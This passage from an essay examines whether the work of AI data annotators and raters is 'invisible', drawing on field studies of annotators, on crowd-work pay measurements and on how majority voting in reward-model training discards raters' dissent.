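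Miceli and Dinika, who drew on data workers' own accounts, point to non-disclosure agreements. One worker who reviewed graphic material could not describe her job even to her psychotherapist, so she said she worked in a call centre, which made the counselling useless. Someone certainly intended that silence, and it is hard to see what trade secret required it. Miceli and Dinika's other evidence is weaker. They argue that the industry scatters its workforce around the world to prevent workers from organising, but a company looking for low wages and many languages would hire in much the same places.

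The best evidence of deliberate deception comes from firms accused of passing people off as AI. *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme*, a 2025 announcement by the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, describes charges against the founder of Nate, an app that promised to complete purchases on any shopping site with one tap. Prosecutors allege that he raised more than $40 million partly by claiming that AI did this, when the automation rate was "effectively zero" and hundreds of contractors at a call centre in the Philippines typed in the orders. According to the indictment, he restricted access to the internal display of the automation rate and told staff that the figure was a trade secret. These are allegations, but they describe the deliberate deception that critics suspect, in this case of investors.

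It's unclear how common such cases are. Williams and Miceli (2023), in *Data Work and its Layers of (In)visibility*, describe workers in Madagascar who watched security footage day and night for supposedly intelligent cameras. They also cite an investment firm's finding that 40 per cent of 2,830 European "AI start-ups" showed no evidence of using AI, and take this as a sign of how many conceal human labour. That does not follow, because a firm without AI may be running ordinary software.

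*Lifting the curtain* (Newlands, 2021) offers evidence of a more routine kind of calculation among companies that sell AI services to other businesses. These companies regularly kept paid workers out of clients' sight, but they needed to admit how much human effort the system took when a client had to help train it. If they disclose the work when they need a client's help and otherwise keep quiet, their silence is probably deliberate.

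Gray and Suri write that the labour is "often intentionally hidden", yet some of their evidence points to indifference. When Gray asked people who hired online workers what they knew about them, the answers ranged from "I don't know" to "Why would I want to know that!?" Suri himself had run experiments on these platforms for years while knowing little about the participants. He told GeekWire that he had not known that workers talked to and helped one another, because the API did not show it.

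Low prices encourage this ignorance. Dahn Tamir, who commissioned work on a large scale, told Irani that reading a worker's email cost more than the task had. The executive in charge of Mechanical Turk said Amazon showed clients so little about workers to save clients from unnecessary decisions and to protect workers from discrimination by race or gender. The second reason deserves some weight, because a worker with a stigmatised name or address may be better off if clients see only an ID number.

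Irani's argument holds even if nobody planned the concealment. If hiding workers saves time, pleases investors and spares engineers some discomfort, companies have little reason to change a system that hides them. For ordinary annotation and rating, this explanation is more convincing than one that assumes a general intention to deceive.

### Which kind of invisibility

The case that raters do invisible work relies mainly on Star and Strauss's idea of the commodity bought at a distance, where the buyer sees neither the worker nor the work. AI rating is the example they left out, and it is more extreme than coffee because an AI user may not suspect that people helped make the product.

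Mechanical Turk's clients, by contrast, knew that people did the tasks, because Amazon never hid it. The company named the service after an eighteenth-century chess-playing "machine" with a man inside, and its chief executive, Jeff Bezos, advertised it as "human-as-a-service". But clients had no occasion to treat any worker as a person. This puts the workers closer to the servant's position, although a servant's employer has at least met her.

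Raters fit the commodity form less well than Ayesha does. An Uber passenger waits while she compares the photographs, whereas a chatbot's user usually gets an answer no rater has seen, because the raters' judgements were used earlier to train the reward model. A developer can therefore say truthfully that a machine wrote the reply and still leave out the people whose judgements helped train it. To include raters, Gray and Suri's demand for "truth in advertising" about human help would have to cover training as well as use.

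The position's main weakness is that its supporters often do not say to whom the work is invisible. Irani is fairly exact, as are Gray and Suri, naming customers and the people who post tasks. Miceli and Dinika write more broadly of an "invisible workforce", although their examples involve several observers. A non-disclosure agreement hid the work from a therapist, and distance separates workers from one another, but the outsourcing company that wrote the contract knew what the worker did.

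Williams and Miceli directly ask "for whom" the work is invisible, but then sort their cases by the kind of work. Users who rate a chatbot's answer for free may not recognise their effort as work. Customers of the supposedly intelligent cameras may not know that people are watching. But clients who pay Kenyan workers less than $2 an hour often know the wage and, by Williams and Miceli's account, consider it fair. Telling customers about the workers might correct the camera case, but it would not tell those clients anything new.

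## The case that invisibility is the wrong diagnosis

People who object to the word "invisible" mostly accept that the AI industry treats many raters badly. They think the word suggests the wrong remedy. Publicity should help if the problem is that nobody sees the workers, but it may change very little if the problem is a low wage that the client already knows about.

### Invisible to whom

An annotator knows what her work is, and her colleagues, her family and the friend who told her about the job usually know too. Anyone who calls the work invisible is describing it from the outside, generally as a Western consumer would see it, and treating that consumer's ignorance as a fact about the worker.

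The questions behind this objection come from Raval (2021), in *Interrupting Invisibility in a Global World*. Raval, who has studied technology workers in South Asia, accepted that the idea of invisible work had been important for understanding the value of labour. But Raval also asked, as Williams and Miceli report, how and for whom the work is invisible, and what happens once others see the workers. Avle and Fox, in *Tech Labor*, their introduction to the essay, mention a more pointed question about whom the talk of invisibility serves. Casilli (2025), in *Digital Labor and the Inconspicuous Production of Artificial Intelligence*, reads Raval as saying that the traditional concept is Western-centric and makes long-standing power relations look simple and natural.

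Annotation is no secret in some of the places where people do it. One annotator's small town on India's west coast had two or three annotation companies when he started and six to eight a year later. In the rural Chinese county that Guanqin He (2026) describes in *Annotating with care, for care*, more than 70 per cent of annotators are women from nearby villages, and many have become certified "AI trainers". One annotator there, Zhang Na, was processing satellite data for a self-driving project when she recognised a road sign a few minutes from her home town. She photographed the screen and sent the picture to her team's group chat.

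The criticism that Casilli presents as a challenge to Star and Strauss is closer to a restatement of their view, since they already treat visibility as relative to an observer. The criticism therefore applies much more to writers who leave the observer out than to the concept itself.

Raval's questions still reveal a gap in Star and Strauss's account, which offers no way to decide whose ignorance matters most. Critics of AI often focus on what chatbot users don't know, which is odd if the concern is wages, because users do not set them.

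### Annotators with plans of their own

The word "invisible" can also make workers sound like passive victims waiting for an outsider to discover them. Guanqin He insists that the Chinese annotators are "not passive victims", pointing to the judgement they use and the families they support.

Wang, Prabhat and Sambasivan (2022), in *Whose AI Dream?*, provide the most detailed evidence on this point. Between December 2020 and July 2021 they interviewed 25 annotators in India by video. They also interviewed 10 people who managed annotation work in several countries and 12 practitioners, most of them engineers, whose AI projects depended on that work. Most of the annotators worked for outsourcing companies and marked objects such as pedestrians and traffic lights in images for self-driving cars.

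All 25 annotators had degrees in engineering or technology, because the companies required them. Applicants did not need experience, and it could count against them because experienced annotators expected more money. Nearly half had found their job through a friend, a classmate or another graduate of their college. Almost all were excited to join the AI boom, and more than half saw annotation as a first step towards becoming an AI engineer.

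Employers encouraged this hope. They advertised annotation as a well-paid and respected part of the AI industry, and one interviewer asked an applicant which self-driving cars he liked. Many applicants also had to pass a coding test, such as writing a short C program to tell odd numbers from even ones, but none of the 25 had to write code as an annotator. The test made the job look more technical than it was. The training that followed dealt mainly with the labelling software and hardly mentioned AI.

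Promotion usually came quickly, but few annotators rose far. Twenty-two had moved up at least once, typically to checking other people's labels after about six months, but only two had risen above senior quality analyst. One had got into data science, which Wang and colleagues credit to online courses he had taken, not his annotation work. Managers said that annotators typically stayed for 12 to 18 months. One woman had never received an annual pay rise at any of the companies she had worked for.

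The annotators had mixed feelings about their work. One thought a sixth-grader could do it, while another loved a video project because it let her see snow. Most took pride in the work and knew that the AI systems could not function without their data.

The annotators also had opinions about how to do the work. A client once rejected a batch of images because they had not separated dry grass from gravel, a distinction the instructions had never mentioned. When one annotator pointed out that the distinction didn't matter if there was a fence, because the car would keep its distance from the fence anyway, the company attributed his suggestion to laziness.

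The sample is small and covers image work done before ChatGPT existed, so it offers little direct evidence about people who now grade chatbots. Wang and colleagues worked at Google Research, part of a company that buys a lot of data work, and recruited their interviewees through agencies. If the annotators knew who was asking, some may have been polite about the industry. Even so, they were ambitious people who had joined a growing industry reasonably expecting to do well, though most did not.

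But workers can be invisible without being passive. The maids in Star and Strauss's paper sabotaged the laundry and hid their cars. Guanqin He defends the women she writes about against the charge of passivity, and she still applies the concept of invisibility to them, calling them part of a "large invisible workforce".

A worker's energy also doesn't protect her from harm. Wen Tian, another annotator in He's research, had to label sexually explicit audio while she was pregnant. The work made her physically sick, but her employer told her there were few other tasks, and she eventually had to take low-paid leave.

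Workers' ambition can even help an employer. Labour scholars have studied this since Harry Braverman argued in 1974 that managers take the planning of work away from workers and leave them only the execution. Qin and Cheon (2026), in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*, recount how critics accused Braverman, too, of treating workers as passive. One of Braverman's successors, Michael Burawoy, studied a machine shop where workers made beating their quotas into a game they enjoyed, and management got more work out of them as a result.

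Something similar seems to have happened in India. None of the annotators thought the coding tests unnecessary or unfair, and they accepted praise in meetings and the prospect of promotion as proper rewards for good work. Any account of their situation has to include what they hoped for, because that hope helped keep them working. The objection about victimhood is a good reason to write about raters differently, but it doesn't show that their work is visible.

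### Paid, specified and counted

A more damaging objection comes from the concept's history. Kaplan Daniels applied it to unpaid housework and volunteering. Rating is almost the opposite, because a company hires people to do it, gives them written instructions and counts the results.

The Indian companies measured and checked annotators' work closely, so it was visible to the analysts and managers who handled it. One annotator's daily target rose from 30 images to 40 the next week, then to 50 and finally to 65. Companies commonly raised the target as soon as most people could meet it. Each quality analyst checked every label in every file from four or five annotators. A senior analyst then checked a sample, and a project manager reviewed the data again before sending it to the client, usually at about 98 per cent accuracy.

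The annotators' grievances are also easy to explain without a theory of invisibility. They often worked more than their official hours, and none received extra pay for it, although a company should pay for all the hours people work. Their targets kept rising, and the job could end with the project.

Qin and Cheon reviewed 313 papers on labour in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use computers, and found that uncovering invisible work was one of the field's standard approaches. They ask whether public recognition and smoother workflows give workers what they need, or whether wages and conditions deserve more attention.

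Their own approach, labour process theory, begins with Marx's observation that an employer buys a worker's capacity to work for a certain time, not a fixed amount of work. Management then has to get as much work as it can out of that capacity. On this theory, the worker produces more value than she receives in wages, and the employer keeps the difference. An employer can therefore exploit someone whom everyone can see. The rising image targets fit this theory well, because the same salary that once bought 30 images later bought 65.

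Qin and Cheon would keep the idea of invisible labour. They want researchers to study how companies profit from such labour, partly because they think that profit is why companies hide it. A designer might respond to unpaid hours, for instance, by building an app that records them. Qin and Cheon would also ask how splitting the job into fragments and changing which time counts as paid allowed the employer to avoid paying for those hours.

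The sceptics' best example is pay for work on ChatGPT. According to Williams and Miceli, contractors in the United States received $15 an hour, while Kenyan workers received less than $2 for similar tasks for the same client. Buyers often justify the lower rate by arguing that paying more would disrupt the local economy. A buyer who makes this argument is already aware of the workers and has decided what they should be paid. Williams and Miceli themselves conclude that visibility is "certainly not enough".

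Being paid and measured does not by itself make a worker visible. Domestic servants, a central case for Star and Strauss, also earned wages and were closely watched. But their example does not show that a failure to recognise a worker's skill explains her wage.

A better reply is that bargaining power depends partly on who can see whom. Workers who cannot find one another cannot compare pay or refuse a bad offer together, and a client who does not know their hours has no reason to object to them. *Making Data Work Count* (2023) attributes falling pay on crowdsourcing platforms partly to designs that restrict workers' bargaining power. Irani and Silberman write in *Interrupting invisibilities, bridging worlds* that Mechanical Turk "works by keeping worlds apart".

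The same separation appeared in India, even though most of the annotators were ordinary employees. The practitioners who used the data knew little or nothing about who had labelled it or how companies had trained those annotators. Clients and annotators could not communicate directly, so questions and complaints went up through team leaders and seldom reached the client. Only one of the 12 practitioners worked for a company that told annotators how their labels had improved its model. Wang and colleagues concluded that formal employment had made the work "more invisible" to clients than it was on a platform, because account managers had replaced the little contact there had been.

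Only this one of the three objections holds, and in a narrower form. The concept of invisible labour adds nothing to a complaint against someone who already knows the facts and chose the terms. The Indian companies set the targets themselves and knew how long people stayed at work. Invisibility may still help explain why their clients did not intervene, although these clients wanted accurate data at the lowest price and might not have intervened even if they had known.

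### What would count against the claim

If every undervalued job counts as invisible, the label explains nothing. *Invisible Labor in Open Source Software Ecosystems* (Meluso and Trujillo, 2025) comes close to this by defining invisible labour as work that is "not fully visible, not appropriately compensated, or both". Because of the "or", an underpaid bus driver does invisible labour even though passengers can see the driver working. The definition also makes it impossible to say that invisibility causes low pay, since low pay alone is enough to make work count as invisible.

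Casilli also objects that every job has parts that nobody notices. A lawyer appears before a judge but also puts papers in files, and a food courier has to maintain a bicycle. Casilli calls these parts "inconspicuous production", a term from the legal scholar Jethro Lieberman, and prefers it to "invisible work", which in Casilli's view labels whole occupations. If Casilli is right, hidden tasks alone do not set rating apart from other jobs. One would need to show that more of the work is hidden than in other jobs, or that hiding it does more damage.

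Meluso and Trujillo at least show that researchers can measure invisibility. They asked open-source developers how visible their work was and whether they received credit for it, and concluded that roughly half of the work was invisible. The survey could have produced a much smaller figure, so it could have proved their claim wrong. A similar survey of raters would be useful, but researchers would also have to question clients and users, because raters can only guess what those groups know.

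*Mechanisms of invisibility* suggests a stricter test than either definition, because Hatton ties invisibility to a loss of economic value. By this test, raters' work is invisible only if a particular observer does not know something important about it and this ignorance leaves the raters worse off.

If clients could say who rated their data, how many hours it took and what training the raters had, the work would not be invisible to them in those respects. The practitioners in Wang and colleagues' study mostly could not. The annotation companies could have answered at least the question about hours, so the hours were not invisible to them.

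The second part is harder to test. The claim would be weaker if clients learnt the facts but left the terms unchanged, or if raters whom clients knew well earned no more and kept their jobs no longer than anonymous raters doing the same tasks. One manager gave Wang and colleagues a limited comparison of this kind. He said the annotators employed directly in his company's American offices had stayed for more than three years, one of them for five, while those hired through outside firms kept changing. Engineers presumably knew the annotators in their own offices better, but those annotators also had a different employer and worked in a different labour market, and either difference could explain why they stayed. A fair test would compare raters in the same country on the same kind of contract, and vary only what the client knows about them.

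## The case that rating is counted but its judgement is not

A client who has never met an annotator may still know how many minutes she spends on each task and how often a checker corrects her. Some researchers therefore argue that raters' output is thoroughly visible but their judgement, such as how they read an unclear instruction or why they preferred one answer to another, is not. A company could publish every figure it collects about raters without revealing that judgement.

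### What two Indian offices counted

The most detailed evidence comes from *Making Data Work Count* (Chandhiramowuli, Taylor and colleagues, 2023), a study of two annotation offices in smaller Indian cities and towns. Between June and August 2022, Chandhiramowuli spent 160 hours there watching annotators work, attending their training and talking to them at lunch and on the bus.

At one office, nearly 100 annotators worked in shifts around the clock for a client that developed AI for shops without tills. When the software could not identify what a customer had taken, the annotators checked the video. Every week the client specified how many people it wanted on each shift. It needed the most at night, when North American shops were busy, and asked for more when there was a match at a stadium with one of these shops.

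On most projects, annotators recorded in a spreadsheet every hour how many tasks they had finished. One team leader told annotators they could go to lunch only if they had done 25 tasks an hour. Tasks for the shops arrived too unevenly for an hourly target, so managers there used average handling time, the mean number of minutes per task. A daily report showed each person's average in green if it met the figure agreed with the client and in red if not.

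The offices logged an error against an annotator whenever a checker changed her answer, so "accuracy" meant agreement with the checker. Managers combined these figures with a third element, "goodwill", to give each annotator a performance score from 1 to 4. Goodwill covered whether she was compliant and flexible, helped her teammates and avoided unplanned leave.

Offices negotiated the targets with clients. Annotators would try a new kind of task for an hour or so and propose their average as the target. On one mapping project they proposed 50 tasks an hour, but the client wanted 60 to 70 and said it had tried some samples itself. Managers had limited room to object because they also hoped to win more work from the same clients. The office that served the shops even checked every task at its own expense. It told the client that accuracy was 99.5 per cent and proposed that the client pay for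 dedicated checkers.

### What the figures left out

The trial hour could not show how tiring the work became. A senior manager complained that clients never acknowledged that someone who can do 50 tasks in her first hour cannot keep up that pace all day for weeks.

The figures were also calculated as if each answer came from one person. But annotators often tilted their screens towards a neighbour to ask whether a shopper was picking up an apple or putting it back. Once, an adult entered a shop with three children, who raced about adding items to the basket while the adult removed some. Several annotators each followed one child through the footage, then agreed on the bill. The records had no place for a joint answer. The goodwill score rewarded helping colleagues, but as a personal virtue rather than as part of how the team reached its answers.

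The clearest loss of judgement happened on a project that compared products for an online retailer. An annotator called Teju could not tell whether an item was a film or a video game. Her colleagues took turns reading the descriptions, and none of them was sure. One advised her to skip the task, since a wrong answer would lower their accuracy and get them a lecture. The client needed people because its software could not settle such cases. Skipping may have been reasonable, since nobody knew the answer, but it did not tell the client what had made the task hard.

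This comes close to Star and Strauss's case of work that counts only as far as it affects a measure. Chandhiramowuli and colleagues borrow the phrase "regime of counting" from Star's later work with Bowker. Their evidence also shows that the judgement is lost when the work is reported to the client. Teju's neighbours saw her judgement and her team leader could have seen it by walking over, but the client received only a table.

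The study covers one company, and its annotators mostly dealt with questions that had a right answer, even if it was hard to find. A rater who compares two chatbot replies often has no right answer to find, so a score based on agreement with a checker should suit that work even less.

### Deciding what the data mean

Clients do some of the interpreting before annotators start work. Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied this process at two companies in 2019. One employed about 200 data workers in Buenos Aires, most of them young people from very poor neighbourhoods. The other, in Sofia, relied on some 60 freelancers who were refugees or migrants from the Middle East. The researchers observed projects at both companies and interviewed 24 people, including managers at other companies and engineers at a firm that used annotated data.

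In one project in Sofia, annotators labelled family photographs and selfies that a client wanted for face recognition on mobile phones. Their emailed instructions were to draw a box around each face and label its sex, age group and "ethnicity", with seven options for ethnicity, including Chinese, Japanese, Korean and "Afroamerican". When the researchers asked how anyone could tell from a photograph whether a woman was over 65, the project's manager, Ali, zoomed in on the skin around her eyes and said that everything was clear. No annotator had asked him any questions about the project.

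Staff at both companies said that quality meant doing what the client expected. The founder of the Sofia firm called for "the standardization of everyone's understanding". Questions went from annotator to reviewer to team leader to the client, whose answer was final. An experienced reviewer in Buenos Aires recalled being certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it, and concluded that she had been wrong all along.

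In the most revealing project, a potential client in Argentina asked the Buenos Aires team to count the vehicles in footage of a petrol station but gave no instructions, so the team had to invent the categories. Within minutes they were debating whether an SUV was a car and whether an ambulance needed its own category. But they worried most about what the client would want, and their quality analyst described trying to see the task from the client's point of view.

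Miceli and colleagues see this as an exercise of power that annotators no longer notice, because the client's categories seem natural to them. They also acknowledge that clear instructions helped annotators, who worked to short deadlines and tended to feel overwhelmed without guidance.

Work in the Indian offices suggests that annotators still exercise judgement that can be hidden, even when the client has already decided what everything means. A client can decide that a product is either a film or a game, but Teju still has to decide which one it is. When a case is awkward, annotators have to work out how to fit it into the client's categories.

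### Signs of a good worker

On online marketplaces, a client often knows only a few numbers about a worker. In *The Problems with Proxies*, Rothschild, Wang and colleagues (2024) interviewed 52 people who had posted AI-related tasks, 46 of them on Mechanical Turk. Thirty-eight posted tasks for research and the rest for commercial products. Most thought of the workers vaguely as the general public.

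These clients relied on what the researchers call proxies, signs that stand in for skill or effort. A common one was a worker's approval rating, the share of past tasks that other clients had accepted. One client considered anything above 95 per cent good, while another insisted on 99. The minimum experience clients required ranged from 50 to 1,000 completed tasks. After the work came in, clients checked how fast people had typed and whether they had always picked option B. They also checked whether workers had noticed trick questions, which one client made so hard that workers called the client an "evil genius".

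Judging work by some of these signs can penalise skilled workers. A client may reject an answer that arrived much faster than expected, but someone who draws boxes around objects all day will be quicker than a client who has tried a few. Other clients took the most common answer as correct and rejected submissions that differed from it, so a worker who disagreed could lose both her pay and her influence on the result.

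Clients in the study sometimes spoke of good data but never of a good worker. They did speak of "bad actors", and they thought about the worker only when they were disappointed with the data. Some of the proxies they used to choose workers were reasonable, though. One client had compared costs and found that workers with Amazon's "Master" qualification were cheaper overall despite their higher price, because their answers were much better. The interviews can show how clients chose these proxies, but not how often clients misjudged workers by relying on them.

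Recent research projects still use much the same signs. *PlaylistEval* (2026), a test of AI systems that judge answers about very long videos, hired Mechanical Turk workers to check its own answers. The workers needed an approval rating of at least 95 per cent and 1,000 approved tasks. Three workers compared each pair of answers and had to choose one. The majority agreed with the test in 147 of 152 cases, but this count does not distinguish two-to-one votes from unanimous ones.

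*RiskCueBench* (2026), which tests whether AI can spot early signs of danger in video, set a stricter entry condition. Workers first labelled 50 videos and stayed only if more than 98 per cent of their category labels matched the experts' consensus. If each video had one category label, a single disagreement was enough to fail. Seven people remained. This is a sensible way to recruit people who will apply the experts' standard, but they are unlikely to challenge it.

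A hidden test works in a similar way during the job. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) recommends mixing in "gold" tasks, whose answers the managers already know, and making them look like ordinary tasks. These tasks catch people who have stopped paying attention, but they work less well for questions on which attentive people disagree, because someone must decide in advance which opinion is correct.

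Some clients would like to know more about how annotators work. Wang and colleagues interviewed 12 AI practitioners, only two of whom thought contact with annotators was unnecessary. More of them believed that knowing how people had produced the data would improve its quality.

### Three votes against two

A small calculation shows how a rater's dissent can vanish between her screen and the reward model. Engineers commonly train reward models with a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. If the reward model gives reply A the score rA and reply B the score rB, the probability that a rater prefers A is:

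P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rA − rB)))

The probability that a rater chooses A over B depends only on the difference between A's score and B's. It is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises above B's. Training adjusts the scores to make the recorded choices as probable as possible.

Suppose five raters compare the two replies, and three prefer A. If the probability of choosing A is p, then the probability of these five votes, in the order they came in, is p³(1 − p)². This is highest when p is 0.6. Putting that value into the formula gives a score difference of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, a mild preference for A.

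If the developer keeps only the majority's choice, the record contains a single "A", which has probability p. Raising A's score always makes that record more probable, so the score has no best value.

| Difference in score | Probability of the single label "A" | Probability of the five votes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 3.1% |
| 0.41 | 60% | 3.5% |
| 2 | 88% | 1.0% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.004% |

With all five votes, the second row fits best. With the majority label, the fit improves with every row down the table. In practice the difference does not grow forever, because engineers stop training or penalise extreme scores, and the same reward model has to fit many other comparisons. But none of these limits depends on how this panel voted, since a three-to-two split and a unanimous vote enter the training data as the same label.

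Keeping every vote shows how the raters split but not why. The difference would be 0.41 whether all five raters were hesitant or three were certain of A and two were equally certain of B. If a developer buys only one judgement per comparison, it discards no votes, but nobody learns whether another rater would have disagreed.

The finished chatbot may also be far more one-sided than the raters were. How one-sided depends on β, the weight of the penalty that keeps the trained model close to its starting version. If the starting model was equally likely to give either reply, then in theory the trained model's odds of giving A over B are 1.5 to the power 1/β. When β is 1, the odds are three to two, the same as the raters' vote. When β is 0.1, they are about 58 to one, so a user would hardly ever see B, even though two of the five raters preferred it.

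### Disagreement treated as error

Raters often disagree when a task depends on opinion. In *SemEval-2026 Task 4* (2026), a shared challenge on judging how similar stories are, pairs of annotators agreed on 831 sets of stories and disagreed on 406. Their agreement scored 0.33, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. The organisers asked a third person to break the tie for 208 of the disputed sets. The organisers called the task "highly subjective", but they estimated how accurate the labels were, as though each set had a correct answer.

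In *The Consensus Trap*, Munir, Mah and colleagues (2026) looked at how researchers handle such cases. They began with 30,897 papers published from 2020 to 2025 at seven conferences on machine learning, language technology, human-computer interaction and AI ethics. A keyword search reduced these to 3,043, screening titles and abstracts left 489, and reading the full papers left 346. Three researchers then grouped the remaining papers by the problems they described.

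The review's main criticism is that researchers often treat annotators as "noisy sensors" whose errors tend to cancel out when their ratings are combined. But when annotators disagree because they have different experiences or values, a majority vote removes the smaller group's view. In one experiment the review cites, changing the make-up of a panel altered 14 per cent of decisions about whether a comment was toxic.

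The review also describes "performative alignment", in which workers who fear not being paid hide their own views and guess what the client wants. The quality analyst in Buenos Aires did something similar when she imagined the client's wishes. If many raters do this, high agreement partly measures how well they guess. A newer problem is that people checking labels suggested by an AI system tend to confirm any that look plausible.

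Munir and colleagues show that these problems recur across several fields, but grouping papers by theme can't establish how common each problem is. They also left out journals and practitioner reports, so their findings are weak evidence about what the leading AI companies do with raters' votes.

Agreement can mislead even when nobody is guessing, as Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026), in *Data Annotation as Measurement*, point out. Annotators may all misunderstand a concept in the same way. From 132 publications and interviews with ten researchers who had run or done annotation, they identify five sources of trouble:

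- The annotator did not follow the instructions.
- The instructions did not settle the case.
- The data did not contain enough information.
- The answer depended on personal values or beliefs.
- The wrong kind of annotator answered, such as an AI system asked for a human preference.

Retraining annotators can reduce their mistakes, but it cannot make a blurred photograph sharper. Managers who see only a low agreement score may still blame the annotators for every disagreement. In *Get Their Hands Dirty, Not Mine*, Zhu and Rzeszotarski (2024) similarly complain that researchers often treat data quality as a matter of cleaning up after annotators, when the researchers cause some of the problems themselves.

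Trying to increase agreement between annotators can even change what a project measures. One of Harvey and colleagues' interviewees had marked sexist stereotypes in trial transcripts. Her team decided to label longer passages because annotators then agreed more often. A lawyer who repeated the same insinuation five times might then count as having made it once. Agreement rose because the team had stopped recording this repetition, which the interviewee believed affects listeners.

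### The engineers' reply

Some disagreement is carelessness. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) describes a project to collect varied preferences about AI replies, so its organisers had good reason to welcome unusual answers. They still removed more than 350 annotators who had failed several checks. Some annotators had pasted in the same comments repeatedly or appeared to have used AI to write them. Keeping every vote from such people would not preserve anyone's opinion.

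The same project also asked annotators to explain their choices and had reviewers rate the explanations. This is a better check than agreement because an unusual answer that a majority vote would discard can be kept if the reason for it is thoughtful. Another check is to ask the same person the same question some weeks later, since someone who clicked at random should contradict herself more often than someone with a minority view. Researchers rarely do this. Harvey and colleagues cite a search of more than 80,000 language-technology papers that found only 56 reporting such a test.

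Engineers can also reply that a chatbot can't both answer a dangerous question and refuse it, however evenly the raters split. Even projects that set out to respect different perspectives face this problem. Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026), in *Reimagining Data Work*, held workshops where journalists and activists labelled news reports about violence against women and discussed their interpretations. They still had to limit how much context to consider and work towards what they call a "tactical consensus". Munir and colleagues themselves sent a paper on to the next stage of their review when two of three reviewers wanted it. Voting is fine when someone needs a decision. The stronger criticism is that developers may throw away the votes afterwards, so nobody can reconsider the decision or see whom it went against.

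Engineers have made progress here. *Data Annotations as Pedagogical Hints* (2026) describes how researchers have gradually moved from treating disagreement between annotators as noise to treating it as information. Some methods train a model on the whole distribution of votes, and others predict how each annotator would answer. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) went further and tried to recover the rule behind each annotator's answers.

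They compiled 483 concepts related to safety, such as ammunition, and used software to mark which ones appeared in each text. They then fitted a simple model to each annotator's past labels to find which concepts led that annotator to call a text unsafe. These models predicted over 80 per cent of labels correctly in tests on AI annotators. Fitting them to people's ratings of chatbot conversations revealed differences between demographic groups that a majority vote would hide. The models could also help to distinguish a difference in values from a misunderstanding, such as when an annotator who should judge only the chatbot's reply also reacts to the user's question.

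The method requires no extra work from annotators, which Oesterling and colleagues count as an advantage because written explanations cost money and people often misreport their own reasons. But the annotator also has no say in how the developer interprets her, and she may never find out if the model's interpretation is wrong. Her judgement becomes more visible, but she gains none of the control over visibility that Star and Strauss thought mattered.

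The rubric is the best counterexample to the claim that rating hides judgement. A lawyer who writes one leaves a record of her reasoning, which is what developers pay for. The people who later apply her rubric are in much the same position as the annotators in Sofia, because someone else has already chosen the categories and a checker can count any departure from them as an error.

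## How much of raters' time goes unpaid

Raters earn money for each task or logged hour. But they also have to find tasks, qualify for them and make sure they get paid, and many pay systems don't count that time.

### Time outside the task

American raters described several kinds of unpaid time to the Communications Workers of America and the advocacy group TechEquity in 2025:

- Searching for tasks. Krista Pawloski, who works on Mechanical Turk, said that good jobs disappear quickly. She and others left their computers on and sometimes started work at 3 a.m.
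- Waiting. A rater may be logged in and ready while the queue is empty.
- Tests and training. A worker can pass an unpaid qualification test and then receive no work.
- Reading instructions. A fact checker in Florida complained of three or four revisions in quick succession, which wasted paid and unpaid hours alike.
- Failed tasks. A client may reject the answer, or the task may expire before the rater finishes.
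- Appeals and suspensions. Outlier suspended one worker for three months, until a manager intervened. The worker suspected that an automatic system had made a mistake.

Some of this time is unpaid but hardly uncounted. If a task expires after an hour, the software has timed the whole hour.

### A week on Mechanical Turk

The most detailed measurement is five years old. Toxtli, Suri and Savage (2021), in *Quantifying the Invisible Labor in Crowd Work*, asked 100 Mechanical Turk workers, 41 in the United States and 45 in India, to install a browser extension for a week. The extension recorded which of the site's pages workers had open and whether they were moving the mouse or typing, so it could separate paid tasks from the other activity around them.

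The workers completed 40,903 tasks. The median worker spent 1 hour 7 minutes a day on tasks and 33 minutes on unpaid activities, a third of the total time. Counting the unpaid time reduced median pay from $3.76 an hour to $2.83. Pay fell by a quarter rather than a third because each figure is a separate median, and the median worker on one measure may not be the median worker on another.

Dealing with payments took the most time, a median of 13 minutes a day. This included checking earnings pages and working on tasks that expired. Watching for new work took 11 minutes, and coping with poor guidance took six. Almost everyone (92 per cent) had started tasks and then handed them back. The researchers suspected this was often because the task did not match its description.

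Only 37 per cent lost work to an expired task, but they lost more time to this than to any other single cause. Those who lost the most tended to accept many tasks at once, probably to stop anyone else from taking them, and then could not finish in time. They were partly responsible for taking this risk, but would have had less reason to take it if good tasks had been easier to find.

Toxtli and colleagues call their result a lower bound. They left out the time workers spent reading instructions because researchers disagree about whether it belongs to the paid task. The extension also didn't count the time workers spent waiting without touching the computer.

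The share of time that went unpaid varied widely between workers. The 21 who had done tasks reserved for Amazon's "Masters" were unpaid for about 20 per cent of their time, compared with 43 per cent for the rest. Experience may have taught them to search efficiently, or Amazon's label may have given them access to better tasks. The study included too few of these workers to show which explanation is right.

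The workers also misjudged their own time. Before installing the extension, their median guess for unpaid activities was two hours a day, but the extension recorded a median of 33 minutes. Elsewhere the paper gives the typical overestimate as only 14 per cent, which is hard to reconcile with these figures. The extension's cautious counting may explain part of the gap between the guesses and the measurements. Even so, surveys that ask people to remember how long they waited should be read with some caution.

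*Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk*, an older and much larger study of 2,676 workers and 3.8 million tasks, also found very low pay, with median earnings of about $2 an hour. The average client paid more than $11 an hour, but the clients who paid least posted far more of the work.

We can learn little from either study about a lawyer writing a rubric. Most of the tasks that Toxtli and colleagues logged took less than a minute, so workers constantly had to look for the next one. Someone who spends three hours on a task searches less often, but loses much more if the client rejects it.

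### Newer evidence from platforms

More recent surveys mostly ask whether workers were paid rather than how many hours they worked unpaid. Fairwork (2025), a research project based in Oxford and Berlin, surveyed 776 online workers in 100 countries between February 2024 and January 2025. About 31 per cent had at some point not received payment for work, and 38 per cent had received it late. Forty per cent did not know they could appeal against decisions. The sample was not designed to be representative, and it included translators and other freelancers as well as data workers.

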